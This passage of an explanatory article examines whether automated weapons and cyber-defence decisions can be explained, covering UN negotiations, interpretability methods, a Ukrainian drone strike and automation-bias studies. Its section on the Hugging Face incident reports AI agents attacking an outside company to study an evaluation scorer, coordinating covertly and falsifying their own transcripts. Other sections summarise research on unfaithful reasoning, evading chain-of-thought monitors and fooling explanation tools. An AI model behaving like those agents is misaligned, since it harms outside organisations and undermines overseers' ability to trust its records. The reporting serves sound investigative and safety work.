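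The ICRC's proposal concerns a weapon's effects, so it does not necessarily require engineers to trace every output through the network. An opaque interceptor might satisfy the proposal if its makers could explain what kinds of object it hits, when it fails and what happens to the debris. The word "sufficiently" in the proposal also leaves much open to interpretation.

The place of explainability in the UN expert group's drafts was unsettled. Before the March 2026 session, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, recorded complaints that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. At that session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, objected that one part of the draft presented its measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, and called for the measures to become the basis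 for legal rules. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had complained in January that the draft required human judgement and control without clearly prohibiting weapons that lacked them.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text in June, a draft final report in July and further suggestions in August, according to a United Nations transcript of the session that opened on 31 August. By then, paragraph 40(c) called for systems to be predictable, explainable and traceable, as well as reliable.

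Most delegates who spoke about that paragraph in the recorded debate wanted to keep some version of it. Spain called the terms cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with such technology, said predictability and reliability were common sense because any responsible commander would want them. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a French proposal to add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia's delegate said that the words have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs only enough of each quality to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful.

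Britain wanted to remove "traceable". Its delegate said that the term generally means being able to reconstruct a system's history, data and decision logic, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. She thought this was close enough to explainability to need no separate word. The two overlap, but removing traceability would drop the requirement that is easier to meet, because a log can record which software version ran and who activated it even if nobody can explain the network's output.

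Britain also wanted the sentence to focus on making outputs explainable to the people who decide on a system's development and use. Those people need explanations, but Deeks and colleagues were worried about explanations to the Security Council, allies and the public, and Britain's wording would not cover those audiences.

The statement from Utrecht offered a fallback in case governments could not agree on the paragraph. It said that other parts of the draft already covered much of what the terms meant. For example, the requirement to anticipate a weapon's effects amounts to predictability. Those parts covered traceability least, so the statement proposed adding a sentence telling states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them "recount and review" how a weapon had functioned. That sentence would probably be more useful to an investigator than the word "traceable".

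### What the September text left out

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed it. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

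Presenting the report the following week, in den Bosch said that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The requirement keeps "understand" and something close to "predict" from the ICRC's three verbs. It applies before an attack and does not in itself oblige anyone to explain afterwards why the weapon selected its target.

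Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered international law as a whole. The rules on whether a state may use force at all, including Article 51, on self-defence, belong to a different branch of law. Even if governments made the September text binding, it would therefore do little to address the main fear of Deeks and colleagues, a system that starts a conflict by itself.

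Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but it does not say which words each objected to. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He claimed that autonomous weapons could have large advantages under humanitarian law, and wanted each state to decide how to keep them under human control. The American delegate praised the report, especially its account of human judgement and control, and said the group had run out of time to agree on other matters, including how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. Neither delegate mentioned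 explainability.

The Utrecht statement gives the nearest thing to a public reason, reporting that some delegations thought the four concepts did not relate to existing duties under humanitarian law. That would fit Russia's view that current law is enough. The objection is reasonable for the word "explainability", which the law of war does not use, but weak for predictability, because an attacker cannot weigh the likely harm to civilians without it. It would also be a poor reason to leave something out of a new instrument, since governments negotiate these partly to add duties that existing law lacks.

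### Two more years

The expert group's report went to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By then 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties, but this majority was not enough because the conference had to decide by consensus. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had also approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for an instrument to be negotiated.

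Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The newspaper, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed them.

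Anews reports that the experts have two years and may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Switzerland had already argued in September that the elements missing from the text should stay under discussion, so explainability could return to the draft. But any government could block it again while the group works by consensus.

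## Whether a machine's decision can be reconstructed afterwards

The terms "traceable" and "explainable," which diplomats argued over, refer to two kinds of reconstruction. Records can show what an automated strike did, but even complete records may not show why the system chose it.

### What the records can settle

Suppose again that a defence has disabled a server abroad. An investigator would want to recover five things.

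| What to recover | In this example |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | The traffic that reached the system before the strike |
| Software version | The exact program and weights that were running |
| Human settings | The threshold, the permitted responses, and who switched the system on |
| Actions taken | Which commands went to which computer, and when |
| The computation | How that traffic produced a score of 0.93 for "attack" |

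An ordinary log can record everything in the table except the last row. It might show that an officer had lowered the threshold the night before, or that the command went to the wrong address. Either finding could be enough for many inquiries. Investigators can also use logs to correct people's memories, as they did with the recordings from the USS Vincennes.

Storage is rarely an obstacle to reconstructing a network defence's decisions. Ten million events a day at two kilobytes each come to 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But a drone may destroy its log when it explodes.

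If the military has kept the weights and the exact inputs, an engineer can run the network again and check that it gives 0.93. The new score may differ in the last decimal places, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions can vary, but this matters only if the original score was almost exactly at the threshold. A successful repeat confirms the record and lets the engineer experiment with altered inputs, but it does not by itself explain why the network gave that score. If the system has kept learning since the strike and nobody saved the earlier weights, the engineer cannot repeat the calculation.

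Someone may also have changed the log. A common protection is to store with each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. The latest fingerprint has to be kept where someone altering the log cannot reach it. This method protects entries after the system has written them, but it doesn't help if an entry was false from the start.

### Which inputs mattered

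Engineers often explain the computation itself by rating how much each input contributed. Suppose a detector uses only how fast requests arrive and whether their address is new. Its score is 0.10 when both are ordinary, 0.30 when only the rate is high, 0.20 when only the address is new, and 0.93 when the rate is high and the address is new.

SHAP, a widely used scoring method, credits each input with its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

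rate: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.93 − 0.20)] = 0.465

address: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.93 − 0.30)] = 0.365

The credits add up to 0.83, the rise from 0.10 to 0.93. An investigator can learn from them that the rate mattered somewhat more, but not that neither input alone would have come near a threshold of 0.9, which is probably the more useful fact. The credits also depend on what the analyst treats as ordinary. Using a busy Monday as the baseline would give different credits for the same strike than using a quiet Sunday. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the credits from a sample.

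In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for networks of even moderate complexity, SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output changes when an input changes. The scores these methods give may still be accurate for a particular detector, but an investigator has to check them by changing the inputs and running the network again.

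### The smallest change that would have stopped it

Another method is to find the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. If the server had sent 1,140 requests a second instead of 1,200, perhaps the score would have been 0.89 and the system would not have responded. Anyone who has the network can check this by running it on the altered input, which makes such a statement much easier to trust than a table of credits.

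It is also a narrower statement. In the example above, either a familiar address or a lower request rate would have prevented the strike, so an official could truthfully report whichever sounded better. A state may be reluctant to publish either, because future attackers could use the information, for example by staying below 1,150 requests a second.

Engineers can also ask a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, to name the smallest change to its input that would have altered its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models make a prediction from a short description, asking them for a changed description that would reverse it, and then running them on the changed version. The changes usually did reverse the prediction but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the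 models tended to propose edits too small to reverse it. An investigator should therefore find the change by testing altered inputs instead of asking the model.

### A simpler copy

Engineers can also train a simple, readable model to imitate the opaque one, and read that instead. A small decision tree might reduce an attack detector to the rule "label traffic an attack if more than 1,000 requests a second come from an address not seen in the past month".

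The copy explains the original only where the two agree, and a high overall rate of agreement can mislead. In the earlier example of false alarms, the detector flagged about one event in a thousand. A copy that called every event harmless would agree with the detector about 99.9 per cent of the time but explain none of the alarms. An auditor should check how often the two agree on the events that triggered a response.

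A method called LIME makes a simple copy of the network that covers only one decision. It generates many slightly altered versions of the event, has the network score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest builder could exploit this method, because the altered versions often look unlike real data and a program can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a classifier that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an artificial example. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless rule. A government that had to account for a strike by a defence system it had built itself could do the same, and might have a motive to.

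A more ambitious approach replaces parts of the network with components people can interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with a language model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their replacement chose the same next word as the original in about half of cases. In a companion study, the group reported that the method gave satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is real progress on a problem that looked close to hopeless when Deeks and colleagues wrote in 2018, but investigators of a particular strike cannot count on their case being one the method can explain.

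### The model's own account

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they act. A defence system built on one might record that the address took part in Monday's attack, that traffic is still rising, that blocking has failed, and that it should therefore disable the server. This record reads like an officer's report, but it may not accurately explain why the system acted.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how completely models' written reasoning accounts for their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint at an answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a complete account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer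 models have replaced both, and the figures may not apply to them, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer, so it is not enough to reconstruct a decision.

The steps a model writes out can also differ from the method it used. Researchers at Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

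Written reasoning is better evidence when the task is too hard to do without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made harmful tasks difficult enough that models had to work through them in writing. The models had great trouble concealing what they were doing without substantial help. An investigator can therefore probably learn more from the reasoning behind a plan that took hours than from a sentence attached to a quick classification. An automated response to a fast attack is much closer to a quick classification.

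### A defence built to be explained

All these methods explain a system after it has been built. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) try to build some of the explanation into the system's limits. Their design, C-MADF, defends a network using only internal steps such as collecting evidence, isolating a computer or blocking traffic.

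The system first analyses old logs to estimate which events cause which others. From this it maps the stages of an investigation and the permitted moves between them. The system has 18 possible actions, and at each stage it sets the probability of every forbidden one to zero before choosing. For example, it cannot go from a first alert to "threat mitigated" without passing through the stages where it gathers evidence.

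Two neural networks then choose among the permitted actions. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other for preventing unjustified disruption. The program refers the case to a person if the networks disagree strongly or if an "Explainability-Transparency Score" is too low. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of three parts, which the designers call clarity, completeness and confidence.

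An auditor could use the map and the log to see which actions were open to the system at each stage and which it took. The auditor could then tell whether the system followed a given rule, such as one against isolating a hospital's server before checking a second source of evidence. But neural networks still choose among the permitted actions, so the map explains the limits on the system better than it explains the system's choices.

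The limits are also only as reliable as the causal estimates behind them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each step has at most a probability ρ of following a false causal link, a response of T steps contains at most ρT such steps on average. If ρ is 1 per cent and a response has 20 steps, that is at most one false step in every five responses on average. Nobody can measure ρ directly on a real network, because the true causes are unknown.

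The researchers tested the design on CICIoT2023, a public collection of attacks and ordinary traffic recorded in a laboratory. The design caught 96.1 per cent of attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three existing detectors. This false-alarm rate rose to 59.4 per cent without the causal map and to 21.2 per cent without the cautious network.

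These are good results for the comparison, but the published figures imply that attacks made up about 86 per cent of the test cases, which is partly why 99.7 per cent of its alarms were correct. On the invented network from the false-alarm example, where one event in a million is hostile, only about one alarm in 19,000 would be real.

The experiment provides much less evidence about explanation. The paper reports that its transparency score rises with the strength of the evidence and the agreement between the two networks, but gives no figures for this. The designers tuned the score towards cases where the action was correct, the causal trail was consistent and the output was stable. A system could meet all three conditions and still display the wrong reasons. One part of "clarity" is a small test of a simpler copy of the main network, checking how closely a straight-line approximation matches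 the network near a given decision, but the paper publishes no separate results for it. Other parts of the score conflict, since "clarity" rewards an explanation that concentrates on a few inputs while "completeness" rewards one that spreads across many.

The researchers did not test the system on a live network or with human operators, so their work does not show whether its displays would help anyone make a better decision. They say they do not consider it ready to deploy.

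### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

The side that launched the drone in the July 2026 strike did not cooperate with the investigators. They had to establish that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight, that its onboard computer could choose a target, and what that computer had been programmed to attack.

The first clue was that the drones had no antennas for remote control, though Homeland Security News Wire says only that they apparently had none. This suggests there was no pilot, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the New York Times investigation, points out that it does not prove the drones chose their targets. They could have followed a route that somebody set before launch.

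The next clue was a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin. Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that the photographed unit was its product, which it sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. The computer can run software that recognises targets, but also software that only navigates. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports Ukrainian intelligence's view that another Russian model, the V2U, uses such a computer to compare what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. This is a weaker claim than saying that the drone chose its target, and she said the strike would be a first only if the findings are confirmed.

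The strongest evidence was the list of things to attack in the computer's unencrypted memory. A drone flying only to fixed coordinates would not need such a list, so a preset route is an inadequate explanation.

The accounts disagree, however, about which drone the computer came from. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) and Tom's Hardware both report that the module and its readable software were in the wreckage from this attack. International Business Times Australia refers to debris from this attack and others. The Insider reports that the modules came from the wreckage of other drones, and New York Times journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the readable memory came from a different drone, investigators know what drones of this kind were programmed to do and have inferred that this one did the same. The inference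 is reasonable, but the two drones could have carried different versions of the software with different lists.

From the wreckage, investigators could therefore recover some of the software and some of the human settings, and establish the point of impact, but not what happened in the last seconds of flight. The published accounts describe propane tanks only as the drone's probable target, and none mentions a recording of the final camera images or of the scores the software gave those images. The drone may have recognised a tank and failed to reach it, or mistaken something else for a tank.

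The memory also could not show who in the Russian forces had picked a gas station, or whether they expected people to be there. A 19-year-old student and two men in their forties died. A prosecutor would need orders and messages to establish what anyone knew about the danger to them, and any such records are in Russia.

Investigators were lucky that the makers had not encrypted the memory. Otherwise, the public evidence would consist only of a common computer and some missing antennas.

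### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The records were far better in a case from the same month. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person having decided on the attack. The case is a well-documented example of machines starting a hostile operation against an outside organisation, although they were not responding to a threat.

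OpenAI let three outside researchers onto its premises for six days. Two were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they went.

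Hugging Face's own team had already reconstructed some 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its logs, but these could not show what the attack was for. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to their exercises, which was an obvious guess. Many agents had been set exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, so stealing them would have gained little. In their messages and reasoning, they constantly returned to the problem that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

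As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check. The attack resulted from a mistaken assumption, which even a complete list of actions would not have revealed.

The tests on hints give reason to be careful with written reasoning, but here other evidence supported it. It matched the messages and how the agents had spent the days before the attack, when most of the traffic on the board was about ways to deceive the evaluation. The project was also long and complicated, and models need to write things down for that kind of work. Although at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. One wrote that its thoughts "aren't necessarily logged", and an account is more believable if its writer did not expect anyone to check it.

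To check whether the agents had coordinated, the researchers matched messages to the agents that had written and read them. They looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. In another random sample, nine of 30 agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise but would give the others information. This is evidence of coordination, because hundreds of programs that happened to make the same choice would not have left such records.

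In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent falsified an entry so that the transcript showed one action when another had taken place. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A fingerprint on the log would not have caught the false entries, because they were already false when the system wrote them. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces.

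The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers were slow to notice. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was describing. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the researchers. A military inquiry into a large automated exchange would probably face the same choice between reading only a sample and relying on a machine to read the rest.

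The researchers also could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of an explanation, which is to change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes. One researcher suggested that the agents joined in because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate, but METR could not investigate this because the effects of training were outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

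Investigators could determine with some confidence what the agents were trying to do and how they organised it, but could explain much less about why these models behaved this way when given an impossible exercise.

### Records that stay closed

OpenAI reviewed everything METR published before its release and could remove any information that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, apart from the cuts it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Readers have to trust METR on this, though it received no payment from OpenAI and was open about the pressures it faced. It admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting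 investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings.

A defence ministry would probably be much less forthcoming than OpenAI. Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box* describes how governments are placing opaque AI inside national-security agencies that are themselves opaque to outsiders. Legislators, courts and the public already struggle to check what such agencies do. Opaque AI makes this harder, and it may leave the agencies' own lawyers unsure of what they are approving.

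Courts often accept that a record must stay secret. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment.

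International courts have even less power to compel disclosure. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), brought after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for certain naval orders. Britain refused, citing secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. But because Albania controlled the waters, they also allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference from the circumstances to prove its case. If a foreign machine disabled a state's server, that state could ask for the same latitude, since the other side would hold nearly all the evidence.

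A victim's logs normally record what arrived and what it damaged. The attacker holds the inputs that triggered the strike, the software version, the settings and the model weights. Ukraine obtained some of this material only because it landed unprotected on Ukrainian territory. A cyber counter-attack may leave only network traffic and a disabled machine.

Secrecy also limits what people with security clearance can check. A member of a parliamentary committee might be allowed to sit in a locked room and read the log of a strike. To test an explanation of the strike, she would need the network's weights, its inputs, an engineer with the same clearance, and permission to run the network on altered traffic. Without those, she would have to rely on whatever explanation the ministry gave her.

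## Whether a human decision supplies the missing reasons

An official who approves a strike often has no way to test the score on her screen, such as 0.93 for "attack", or the sentence of explanation that may come with it. If she approves because the score is high, her name goes into the record, but the score is still the only reason for the strike.

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argued in MIT Technology Review that it is an illusion to think people can intervene in a war run with AI, because nobody fully understands how the AI works. The opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief describes armies that still nominally require human approval when there are too many targets to review and the fighting is too fast for people to react. Ukrainian officials say that their Avengers software filters targets and does not replace human judgement. The piece raises the question of when human validation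 becomes "a fiction", because exhausted analysts are approving recommendations they cannot re-evaluate. It gives no figures on how often those analysts reject a recommendation, so it is better evidence that they are under pressure than that they have stopped checking.

An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people will cope with such pressure by bundling decisions together, deferring too much to the AI, changing its settings without permission, and sometimes deceiving their superiors. All of these would also damage the record. For example, if an officer approves 40 targets with one click, an auditor will find 40 approvals but won't be able to tell which targets the officer looked at.

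*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article calling for limits on AI weapons, describes the US response to questions about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The Department of War said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. Somebody presumably approved those strikes, but the approval evidently left no record of whether AI was used.

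### What a second look can add

In the invented network from the false-alarm example, about one alarm in a thousand was real. An official who looks at nothing except the alarm cannot improve on those odds. If she gathers separate evidence, she can combine the two:

new odds = old odds × k,

where k is how many times likelier the evidence is if the attack is real than if the alarm is false. Suppose a power company reports damage of a kind that is 100 times likelier in a real attack. The odds rise from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises them to 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. Rereading the alarm has a k of 1, however senior the reader.

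An explanation of the score falls in between. It comes from the same traffic as the score, so it adds little information about who sent that traffic. But it may help her apply what she already knows. If the explanation lists a burst of requests at two in the morning, and she knows that an ally tests its servers then, she has a reason to doubt the alarm, based on information the network lacked.

### How often people follow a wrong machine

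Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In most of these they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

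People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The task had two possible answers, and participants had averaged only 2.65 correct out of five during practice, so they were nearly guessing and had good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence about who follows a machine's advice than about who trusts a machine too much.

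Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

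This is encouraging because it suggests that training may help. But the cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference, though they cannot show that West Point's teaching caused it. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT made AI familiar. And the cadets were students earning a little course credit, a very different situation from that of an officer deciding whether to fire.

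The 8.3 per cent probably also understates the problem, because the published counts appear to include easy rounds where the participant had already made the same mistake as the wrong advice and had nothing to switch. The rate would be higher among people who started with the right answer. The same difficulty affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, since many participants counted as rejecting it may already have agreed with it.

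The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which may matter more to people who defend networks. Security staff surveyed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI above the risk that it would make things up. They can discard a false alarm after reviewing it, but an attack that the AI misses may do great damage. Requiring a person to approve each response does not catch attacks that the AI never flags.

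People may be worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine a very reliable system with a human check. A reviewer who has seen 5,000 correct alerts in a row has little practice at spotting a wrong one, and has learned that looking for one is usually a waste of time.

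*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which people followed wrong AI answers about three-quarters of the time, and did worse with a 30-second limit. The gap between that figure and the cadets' 8 per cent suggests that the rate of automation bias depends on the task, the people and whether they can check the answer for themselves.

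Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes deliberated for longer but tended to follow incorrect AI advice more. The researchers describe this as a trend, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that people will review AI advice carefully just because the decision is grave.

### When explanations help the reviewer

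Explanations do not reliably solve this problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review reporting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

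Suppose a security system explains an alert by listing three log entries in which a new account copied the password file. An analyst can open the entries and check whether this happened. If the system instead displays "behaviour consistent with a state-sponsored attacker", the analyst has no specific evidence to check, though the sentence may still make the alert more persuasive.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared several styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

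| Explanation shown with the AI's advice | Correct decisions | Average time | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 54.2 |
| Short rationale in plain language | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the advice | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar, with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 77.9 |

Participants did significantly better with either of the last two styles than with either of the first two. The plain-language rationale was the fastest to use, but Rajhans does not list its gain over the confidence bar as significant. Novices sometimes accepted the rationale uncritically, and its fluency seems to have raised their trust without giving them much to check.

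People worked hardest with explanations that stated what would have changed the advice. Some versions had sliders, so users could alter a detail of the alert and watch the recommendation change. One analyst praised this as the clearest way to test the AI's logic against their own. This style was also the slowest, though only by about two seconds per alert.

The study was small, with only 96 judgements for each style, so the gap between the best and the worst is about 16 decisions. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show that any of them works better than a recommendation alone. Participants had no deadline. The trust score came from a questionnaire, which measures how much people trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust. Rajhans, who works for the security software company Palo Alto Networks, says that larger field studies should test the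 results.

Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes as future work. Senior and junior analysts would review alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, while the researchers varied the reasoning, sources and confidence levels shown. So far, claims that explanations will help hurried reviewers rest mostly on experiments without time pressure.

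Requiring people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation can help where explanations fail. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people then rely on AI less blindly. Deciding first also leaves a better record. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of intrusion alerts for drones, logs what operators decided before and after they saw the AI's advice. The researchers can therefore count how often operators dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one, which a log of only the final approval would not show.

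But *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that withholding the recommendation may lead experienced analysts, who already tend to distrust AI, to rely on it too little. Its system shows analysts the evidence for and against each type of attack and makes no recommendation. An analyst who decides this way at least has to choose which evidence to believe, and can later report that choice.

### The Patriot batteries, the Vincennes and Petrov

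Three well-known military alarms show how differently a person's decision can turn out. None of them involved a modern neural network.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the screen of an American Patriot battery showed a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile coming towards the crew. The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

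A British inquiry later gave quite a full account. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover many models from around the world. The crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

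Ten days later, another Patriot display showed a ballistic missile where an American F/A-18 was flying, and the battery shot it down, killing the pilot. Ballistic missiles arrive even faster, so crews have even less time. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In the Tornado's case, a human in the loop made the decision because of the symbol on the screen.

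The crew of the USS Vincennes had more time and better data. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Data in the ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a code that airliners use, but the crew took it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. An operator reported a military code associated with F-14s, though recordings showed the airliner had not sent one. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

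Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. They treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, which is perhaps too simple. The data were right, but people had to interpret them, and the display gave altitude as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Either way, the crew could explain afterwards what they had believed and why they had fired, and their reasons were specific to the case, though false in several important respects.

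On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to report to his superiors, who would have had less than half an hour before the missiles landed. He told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

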